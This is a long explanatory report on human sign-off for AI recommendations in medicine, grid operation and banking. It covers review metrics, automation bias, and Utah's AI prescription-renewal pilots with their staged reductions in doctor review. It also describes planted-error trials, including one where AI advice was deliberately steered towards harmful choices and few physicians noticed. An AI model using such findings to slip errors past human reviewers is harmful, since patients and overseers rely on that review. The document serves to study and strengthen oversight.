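# Human sign-off for AI recommendations that would normally need a licensed professional: medicine, energy and payments

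## What professional approval is and how to tell whether it works

Sign-off is the approval a recommendation needs from an authorised person before it takes effect. Hospitals, electricity companies and banks relied on it long before AI systems began to write some of the recommendations. A hospital program may now propose a dose of a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys work poorly. Software in a grid control room may propose a switching order, an instruction to open or close breakers so that a crew can work on a transmission line. A bank's AI agent may match an invoice to a contract and propose a transfer of several million dollars. The software could often carry out the step itself. Whether a physician, an operator or a bank officer must still approve it first depends partly on the law and partly on whether that person notices when a recommendation is wrong, because otherwise approval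 does not protect patients or account holders.

### What a licence does

Only people who hold a licence may do the work it covers. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products* allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". A dose calculated by software is therefore only a suggestion until a licensed practitioner adopts it. Utah has begun to loosen this arrangement in pilots where doctors review fewer AI prescriptions at each stage.

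State boards license physicians in the United States. *Protection of the Public* describes how these boards verify an applicant's education and training, require passes in national examinations and check the applicant's disciplinary record in other states. Maine Revised Statutes' *Purpose of occupational and professional regulatory boards* makes protecting public health and welfare a board's sole purpose, and Minnesota Statutes' *Scope and Purpose* (2023) gives the state's medical board a similar primary duty.

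The licence also makes its holder accountable. According to *About Physician Discipline*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, a board can respond to a complaint by investigating, holding hearings, imposing fines or public reprimands, and suspending or revoking the licence. In some states, a physician can be disciplined for improperly delegating the practice of medicine to an unlicensed individual. Legislators wrote that rule with human assistants in mind, and it does not fit software well.

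NERC sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. Its standard *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to staff their real-time control positions with system operators who hold a valid certificate. Transmission operators must be competent in areas including protection equipment, voltage and emergency operations. A person without the certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has approved further standards that require companies to train their operators, verify that each can perform the tasks and give all of them emergency training.

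Banks authorise their own approvers. FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a checklist for federal bank examiners, covers dollar limits for the staff who enter or approve payments, and dual control, which requires one person to enter a payment order and another to approve it. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, the equivalent guidance for credit unions, tells them to give named employees the authority to request or approve wires, and lets a credit union with few staff use a board member as the approver. Neither document lists a personal licence among its controls. A bank officer who approves a bad payment may lose their job or their authority to approve payments, but usually has no professional licence that could be revoked.

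That difference matters when an employer wants faster approvals. A physician who refuses to sign can cite a duty that the hospital did not create and cannot waive, whereas a bank officer's authority comes from the same institution that sets the workload. But physicians are not wholly independent. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* notes that hospitals also decide which procedures each clinician may perform on their premises and can suspend that permission.

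### Recommendation, action and the timing of review

A recommendation takes effect only when somebody or something carries it out, such as when a pharmacist fills a prescription, a breaker opens or money leaves an account. System designers can require a person to approve the recommendation before that happens, or they can let the software act and have a person review the action afterwards.

Prior review means checking a recommendation before anyone carries it out, and sign-off is prior review with the power to refuse. Retrospective review means checking a decision after the fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, and systemic oversight, in which developers watch performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. According to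 the paper, any intervention requires an overseer who understands enough to recognise that something is wrong and has enough control to change it.

How much retrospective review can repair depends on the action. The FDIC describes settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, as "immediate, final, and irrevocable", so a reviewer who finds a wrong transfer the next morning can help prevent the same error in later payments and perhaps ask the recipient to return the money. A doctor who finds a wrong repeat prescription the next morning can often still phone the patient before much harm occurs. A mistaken switching order may black out a district within seconds, although the operator can close the breaker again.

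Sampled review covers only some decisions, usually after the fact. It costs less than reviewing every decision and can reveal recurring faults, but it can easily miss rare errors. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer checks 50 of them, there is about a 36% chance that the sample contains no errors. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises to about 55%.

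Some institutions choose which cases a human reviews instead of drawing them at random. Under escalation, the AI system passes a case to a human to decide, typically because the system is unsure. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that an institution with time for a fixed number of reviews does best to review the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further review then saves no more than the one before. This ranking of cases relies on the system's estimate of its uncertainty, so an error made with confidence may never reach a reviewer.

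### Catch rate, false override rate and agreement rate

Three rates describe what a reviewer does. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer stops or corrects. The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer wrongly changes or rejects. The agreement rate is the share of all recommendations the reviewer accepts. The agreement rate is the easiest to report because institutions can read it from their records, but it does not show how many errors reviewers caught.

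The table shows the results for four imaginary reviewers given the same 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. It assumes that a reviewer who stops an error replaces it with the right decision.

| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Stops the 20 errors and nothing else | 98% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
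| Rejects 20 correct recommendations and passes every error | 98% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Stops 12 errors and changes 29 correct recommendations | 95.9% | 60% | 3% | 96.3% |

The reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches no errors, so a 98% agreement rate is equally consistent with a perfect reviewer and a useless one. The last row is the most realistic case. The reviewer there leaves more decisions wrong than the one who approves everything, but is still worth having if a missed error does far more damage than an unnecessary change.

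A catch rate is hard to measure in live work because nobody knows which accepted recommendations were wrong. *Human review*, an audit checklist from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override with its reasons, keep caseloads manageable and use qualified, independent reviewers. The log records only what reviewers changed, so somebody has to find what they missed by independently checking a sample of accepted cases or planting known errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors where natural ones are rare, but warn that the results hold only for the kinds of error tested. They also insist on scoring false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise seem perfect. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*,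 proposes a similar record with an extra category for ambiguous cases that the reviewer passes to someone else to settle.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) made such a measurement with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. They used an AI coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a planted defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, so time on the task was a much better sign of success than their own confidence. Skill made a difference, with beginners catching 17% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The participants had no licence at stake, and a physician or a grid operator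 may well do better.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how it leads people to overlook problems the system failed to flag or to act on its wrong advice. The report finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

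A low catch rate does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure from earlier research, which counts cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without the agent, so their 39% cannot separate automation bias from the difficulty of the tasks.

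Studies that compare people with and without AI advice reach different results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which concerns court rulings against parties who never answered a lawsuit, reviewers relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from correct advice than they lost from wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where the model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Participants who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The second result is more worrying for escalation, which usually sends the hardest cases to a human.

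*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes working conditions among the requirements for real oversight: reviewers know they may override the AI's recommendation, their training includes cases known to be wrong, and overriding does not hurt their careers even when their employer measures throughput.

### When review is worth its cost

A simple sum combines these quantities:

net benefit per case = e·c·H − (1 − e)·f·K − D

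Here e is the AI system's error rate, c the catch rate, H the harm of an uncaught error, f the false override rate, and K the harm of a wrong override. The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the second is the harm the reviewer adds by changing correct recommendations. The last term, D, is the cost of the review and the delay it brings.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer catches 60% of an AI system's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct recommendations. An uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 units, a wrong override 50 and each review 5. If the system errs in 2% of cases, review prevents an average loss of 12 units per case. Wrong overrides add back about 1.5 and the review itself adds 5, leaving a net benefit of about 5.5 units. If the system errs in 0.5% of cases, review prevents only 3 units of loss and the other two losses barely change, so the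 result is a net loss of about 3.5 units. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%. At 0.5%, even a flawless reviewer would only break even, because unreviewed errors would cause an average loss of 5 units per case, the same as the loss from each review.

Lonkar proves a version of the same rule, in which review is worthwhile only when the chance that the output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. Here r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. Different fields in a document therefore need different thresholds, since a wrong amount and a misspelt street name cause different losses.

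The terms also depend on one another, because a more suspicious reviewer raises both c and f. In one of Gan and Gan's simulations, a reviewer without automated help detects 50% of errors at a false alarm rate of 5% and 79% at a rate of 20%. In the example with a 2% error rate, that extra suspicion prevents about 5.8 more units of harm per case but adds about 7.4 units through wrong overrides. It would reduce total harm if a wrong override did less than about 39 units of harm.

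The catch rate may fall as the AI system improves, even if the reviewer behaves sensibly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In its example, a missed error takes 600 minutes to put right, and checking is not worth the time when the error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that rate, the reviewer misses errors in a constant 0.85% of cases, which implies a catch rate of about 92% when the system errs in 10% of cases and about 58% when it errs in 2%. A hospital cannot assume that the catch rate it measured with last year's software still holds for this year's.

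Reviewers who trust the system too much do worse than this. If they believe it errs a tenth as often as it does, Lijo calculates, they appear to save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes once the time spent repairing the damage is counted. He tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking financial briefs. When he gave it an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may react differently to an understated error rate, but the loss is calculated the same way whoever does the checking.

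An average H can also mislead. A mean harm of 1,000 may come from 99 harmless errors and one that causes 100,000 in harm. A reviewer who catches only the harmless ones has a catch rate of 99% but is almost no use. Supporters of mandatory sign-off can fairly answer a negative result by pointing to such rare disasters, or to accountability, since the calculation leaves out the value of having a person who answers for the decision. Opponents can point to D, which may be very large if a patient waits days for a signature or a grid operator has seconds to act.

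Both sides need to know the error rate, e, and it takes many checked cases to show that it is low. By the formula Lijo uses, an institution that wants 95% confidence that e is below 0.5% must audit about 600 recommendations and find no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, Lonkar gives a figure of about 2,995. Both numbers assume that the cases are independent, which invoices from one supplier or scans from one machine usually are not.

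## Utah's AI prescriptions, with less doctor review at each stage

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions for state residents. At first doctors check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later they check renewals after the patient has the drug, and finally they check only a small sample. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah has since made similar agreements with four other companies, and under one of them software chooses a patient's first prescription for acne.

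These agreements are part of a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator suspends named rules for one supervised trial. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to make these agreements. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that enforces a rule must also sign any agreement to suspend it. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

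### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Doctronic and the two state bodies signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the deal in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is still titled a draft, although all three parties signed it.

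Under the contract, Doctronic's software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The Division promises not to enforce the state's rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. It also treats the software as meeting some duties that state law places on telehealth providers, such as documenting the patient's history and symptoms. Other state law still applies, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

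Utah cannot suspend federal law, which lets a pharmacy dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's order. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had nevertheless signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Office maintains that a licensed practitioner does issue each order, because every renewal carries the name of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the software. In the later stages, pharmacies therefore receive prescriptions before the doctor named on them has read them.

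Under the contract, the Division also will not discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The Office tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", which is only partly true. The patient can still bring a malpractice claim, and the company must insure against one or set money aside. But the Division has given up its power to act against the named doctor's licence, the sanction that most clearly separates a physician's approval from a bank officer's. As the clause is worded, a doctor who reads a renewal and misses a problem may be more exposed to discipline than one who never reads it, because reading it goes beyond being the named prescriber.

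### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, for several years and has run out of refills. She opens a free account. Before she goes further, the site must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI, how Doctronic will use her data and where she can complain to the state. She proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name from the photograph and compares the name with her identity. If it cannot match the two, the request ends and she gets an address for technical support.

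The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions and dispensed drugs. If her own doctor doubled the dose last month, for example, the bottle in the photograph would be out of date, but the newer prescription should appear in the records and the case would go to a provider licensed in Utah. If nothing conflicts, the software asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had.

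The software applies clinical guidelines to her answers, then either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the case to a doctor. It should escalate when the case is complex, when information conflicts or when the drug may be causing a problem, and she can ask for a doctor at any point. An approved renewal reaches the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor instead of filling it. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician.

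The software cannot see everything her own doctor could. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) compares the Surescripts record with a full medical record and finds that Surescripts does not reliably include recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or the hospital notes that explain why somebody stopped a drug. If the woman's kidney function has worsened since her last blood test, her usual dose may no longer suit her, and she may not know it.

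The Office decided not to require access to patients' full records. It argued that ordinary renewals also rely on limited information, since covering doctors often work through queues of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval. The Office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and requiring full records could exclude many of them. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that the company record why any patients decline.

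The argument from ordinary practice is reasonable, but the Office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It also claimed that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and in the same memorandum the Office asks for current laboratory values before Doctronic renews any of them.

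Missing records also weaken sign-off, because a doctor who judges a renewal from the information the software gathered will be missing the same records unless they ask for more.

### The three stages and the rules that apply now

The original contract sets out three stages. Licensed physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

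The state has since changed the rule for leaving the first stage. Each group of medicines now moves to the second stage separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office has approved the move. Under the old rule, 250 patients who mostly wanted blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review of a blood thinner that only a few of them took. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors must review at least 2,250 renewals in advance before the whole list reaches the second stage. The state now counts prescriptions instead of patients, so one person taking three medicines can account for three prescriptions.

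In the second stage, the contract requires doctors to retrospectively review every renewal for the 1,000 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, instead describes Doctronic checking 10% of cases in that stage. The Office's published list of changes to the contract covers only the new 250-per-group rule and the removal of two drugs, the headache medicine butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, so the full review requirement still applies.

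Doctronic's contract names measures such as the agreement rate but sets no targets for them, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has to judge whether the results are good enough. The Office does set targets for Legion Health, which renews antidepressants and other maintenance psychiatric drugs under a later agreement. Legion's agreement rate must be above 98% on its first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Its software must also pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

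Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. Any continuation requires a new decision by the Office, which does not mention an extension in its Q&A.

### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, when doctors still had to approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported the figures. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the software, bringing the share of recommendations accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. Doctors thought the software was right to escalate in 69% of the escalated cases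 and too cautious in 31%.

These percentages imply that the software recommended renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor questioned about 65 of those recommendations, and about 22 were accepted by neither doctor. Once the software sends renewals directly to pharmacies, patients could receive drugs in cases like those 22 before any doctor has reviewed the request.

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor, because second doctors reviewed only disputed cases and so could only raise it. They might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first doctors accepted. Suppose second doctors had reviewed every recommendation and also questioned 9%, with both doctors questioning the same 3%. At least one doctor would then have questioned 15% of recommendations, and both would have accepted only 85%, which is 12 points lower than the rate that counts either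 doctor's approval.

State officials see most of the disagreement as normal variation between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This comparison is a sensible way to judge whether the software behaves like a typical doctor, but it cannot reveal an error that all the doctors would make from the same incomplete record.

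Neither outlet gave the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. If there had been 250 requests, with 180 recommended for renewal, the true first-reviewer agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 94% because of chance alone. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company had an interest in reaching the next stage. The Office had begun an independent review by the time the results came out. In October, Tullis (2026) reported that Utah had signed six outside evaluators for its health pilots.

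The evidence Doctronic offered before the pilot had similar limits. In its proposal, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Two company founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care requires a different skill from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

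Even an independent agreement rate of 91% would not show what share of the software's errors doctors catch. If 2% of its 720 recommendations were wrong, or about 14, the 65 that the first doctor questioned might include all 14 errors or none. The state could find out by mixing deliberately wrong renewals in with real ones, much as researchers have given doctors wrong AI advice in trials, or by asking outside doctors to check accepted renewals against patients' full medical records.

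The escalations show the opposite mistake, in which a patient waits for a doctor unnecessarily. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The Office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic does loosen the software, the Office will need new results, because the old agreement rate was measured on a more cautious version that left the harder cases to doctors.

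### How much a clean record proves

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a safety update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When Doctronic's doctors disagreed with the software, the company rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside red team, testers who try to make a system misbehave, had found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

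Statisticians have a quick way to see how much a run without errors proves, called the rule of three. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence. The exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

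After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 cases also have none, that upper limit falls to about 0.24%. Even at 0.24%, a service that grew to 100,000 renewals would have about 240 serious errors.

Even these limits hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a serious error rate of about 2%. Some harm may also appear only after monitoring ends. A patient whose kidneys slowly worsen on an unsuitable dose may not connect the problem with a renewal and so never report it.

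A doctor approved every renewal in the first stage, so the clean record from that stage also cannot show how patients would fare if the software acted alone. The renewals that doctors questioned are better evidence of that, so the Office should publish how many there were and why doctors questioned them, along with the percentages.

Sampled review adds evidence slowly. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month in the last stage and doctors check 10% of them. Collecting the roughly 3,000 clean reviews needed for a limit of 0.1% would then take 30 months, or 60 if doctors checked 5%. Doctronic's contract runs for at most 24 months, including its one possible extension.

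### The Medical Licensing Board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on medical licensing, recommended in a letter that the Office suspend the Doctronic program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they wanted medical professionals to review such proposals before launch. They argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. Without one, they warned, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

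The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Office and the Division replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They saw no need for suspension because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. They also noted that the Board's role was advisory and complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting, but they invited the Board to look at the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

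The state's main argument was sound in April, when every renewal still needed sign-off, but it weakens as the pilot advances. The Board objected to software renewing prescriptions without a fresh medical assessment, which will happen only after full prior review has ended. A stronger defence of the later stages would be that the software's questions are themselves a fresh assessment. The state also made this point in its letter, since the software must check for side effects, interactions and allergies at every renewal.

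Whether that is enough depends partly on what doctors do now. If they reassess each patient, as the Board described, the software has to match a demanding standard. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any patient contact, in which case the software's questions could be an improvement. The Office took a similar view but acknowledged that national data on how closely doctors examine each renewal are limited. Independent doctors could help settle this by checking both the software's renewals and ordinary ones against full medical records.

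Supporters of the pilot also point to the harm done when patients don't take their medicines as prescribed, and the Office cites estimates that this causes about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including having no refills left and being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals can therefore address only part of that 30%. The Office said in its safety update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of its measurements of them for later stages.

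Other groups took the Board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, supported suspension and warned that pressure to work quickly could turn physician supervision into "rubber-stamp approval". It wanted medical boards to require records of when doctors intervene or reject the AI's output. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the Board in June to urge strong safeguards and physician oversight. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello of Stanford thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries and worried that a vendor might make large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania called for AI itself to be licensed.

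The dispute changed the pilot. The Office set up a joint working group with the Board and took flecainide off the drug list after Board members raised concerns about it. In its May memorandum, the Office proposed that the software ask about bleeding before renewing the clot-preventing drugs and escalate if the patient reports any. Officials had also found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed to remove the clause and lift the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

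### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October Utah announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI renews existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does, and screens them for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness uses questionnaire answers to assign a diagnosis code and draft pelvic floor exercises for women, many of them recovering from childbirth. Licensed physical therapists review its plans in the first stage. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) notes that all three pilots could eventually deliver care without human review.

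Nolla Health goes furthest because its software starts treatment. Patients photograph their faces from five angles and fill in a medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels, but it may not prescribe pills. It must stop and refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

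The table compares Nolla's stages with those of the two older pilots.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, two doctors per prescription |
| Full retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
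| Agreement rate needed to advance | No number in the contract | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |
| Other condition | Office must approve the move | Automatic escalation for listed dangers | No missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the software refer the patient to a doctor at once. The Office also requires Nolla and other companies that start new treatments to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. Doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

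Nolla must meet a stricter test than Doctronic did in some respects, although acne creams are less dangerous than many of Doctronic's drugs. Two doctors check each early prescription, and the Medical Licensing Board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. According to HealthDay, Nolla was the first company to meet the Board before approval. The lower risk weakens the case for permanent full review. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling, and that two doctors' time for every such prescription is a lot to spend on preventing them. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards required to practise medicine on its own.

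Whether a company meets the 95% mark depends on how the state counts disagreements. Doctronic would fail with the first reviewer's rate of 91% but pass with the 97% rate after second opinions. Two doctors review every Nolla case, so the state has to decide whether one approval is enough.

The ban on missed hard stops addresses the more serious errors, but a small trial can prove little about them because only patients who have a hard-stop condition can reveal a miss. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the software refers all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula because the rule of three (3/n) is too crude for so few cases. If 50 of the first 500 patients have one and the software misses none, the limit is still about 6%. Nolla could test the software much faster by giving it several hundred invented patients who should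 all trigger a hard stop, though real patients may describe their conditions less clearly or leave them out.

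## Trials of whether doctors catch wrong AI advice

In planted-error tests, researchers attach AI advice they know to be wrong to a written case about an invented patient (a vignette) and see how the doctor responds. Doctors often follow the advice. Results are better in breast screening, where radiologists read real images with AI support, and in a chain of Kenyan clinics where the software checks the clinician.

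### The Lahore trial

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six invented patients, 264 cases in all, with ChatGPT's advice available. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. *Trust or Verify?* describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

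The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups. Everyone had 75 minutes, could use their normal reference sources, and could open or ignore the recommendation that ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) gave for each case. The control group received the six recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put errors in three of them. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

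The control group averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the control group's cases and 76.1% of the other group's.

The lower score appears to be an average over all six cases, including three where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since it could not have misled those who didn't.

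These results don't show how often doctors catch wrong advice, because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without AI. They fit two explanations. If the doctors would have scored 74% unaided, correct advice raised the control group's score by 11 points and the errors barely hurt the other group. If they would have scored 85% unaided, correct advice didn't help and the errors caused the whole gap between the groups.

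The doctors' leading diagnoses give a rough idea of the catch rate. If we again assume that the groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, doctors named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. The true catch rate could be well below that, because the figure includes doctors who never opened the advice, and some planted errors may have concerned the evidence or the next steps rather than the diagnosis.

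*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a larger experiment on neurological intensive care, with worse results. In it, 225 physicians read written cases with AI advice, some of which the researchers had deliberately steered towards a harmful choice. The physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two noticed the manipulation. The 49.4% may overstate the danger from everyday errors, because someone who sets out to mislead a doctor can write more persuasively than a model that makes an ordinary mistake.

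### Wrong advice from any source

In a reply to the Lahore trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information makes doctors do worse. A doctor who reads a mistaken letter from a specialist, for example, will do worse than one who reads a correct letter. On this view, the trial shows that doctors use the information they are given. To show that wrong advice misleads doctors more when it comes from AI, the trial would have needed a group that received the same wrong advice from a person.

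Later work gives the objection some support. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI system or a human specialist.

Even if the objection is right, a doctor's signature is no safer, since the error still reaches the patient, but it means a hospital should compare the AI with a human consultant. If doctors are no better at stopping a consultant's mistakes, software that errs less often than the consultant leaves patients better off even when review is weak. However, a faulty model may give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, whereas a poor consultant harms only their own patients. The objection also helps to explain why 20 hours of AI training did so little. The course taught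 doctors to distrust one source, but their weakness may lie in how they handle advice in general.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

The Lahore team tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, but this time both groups received them.

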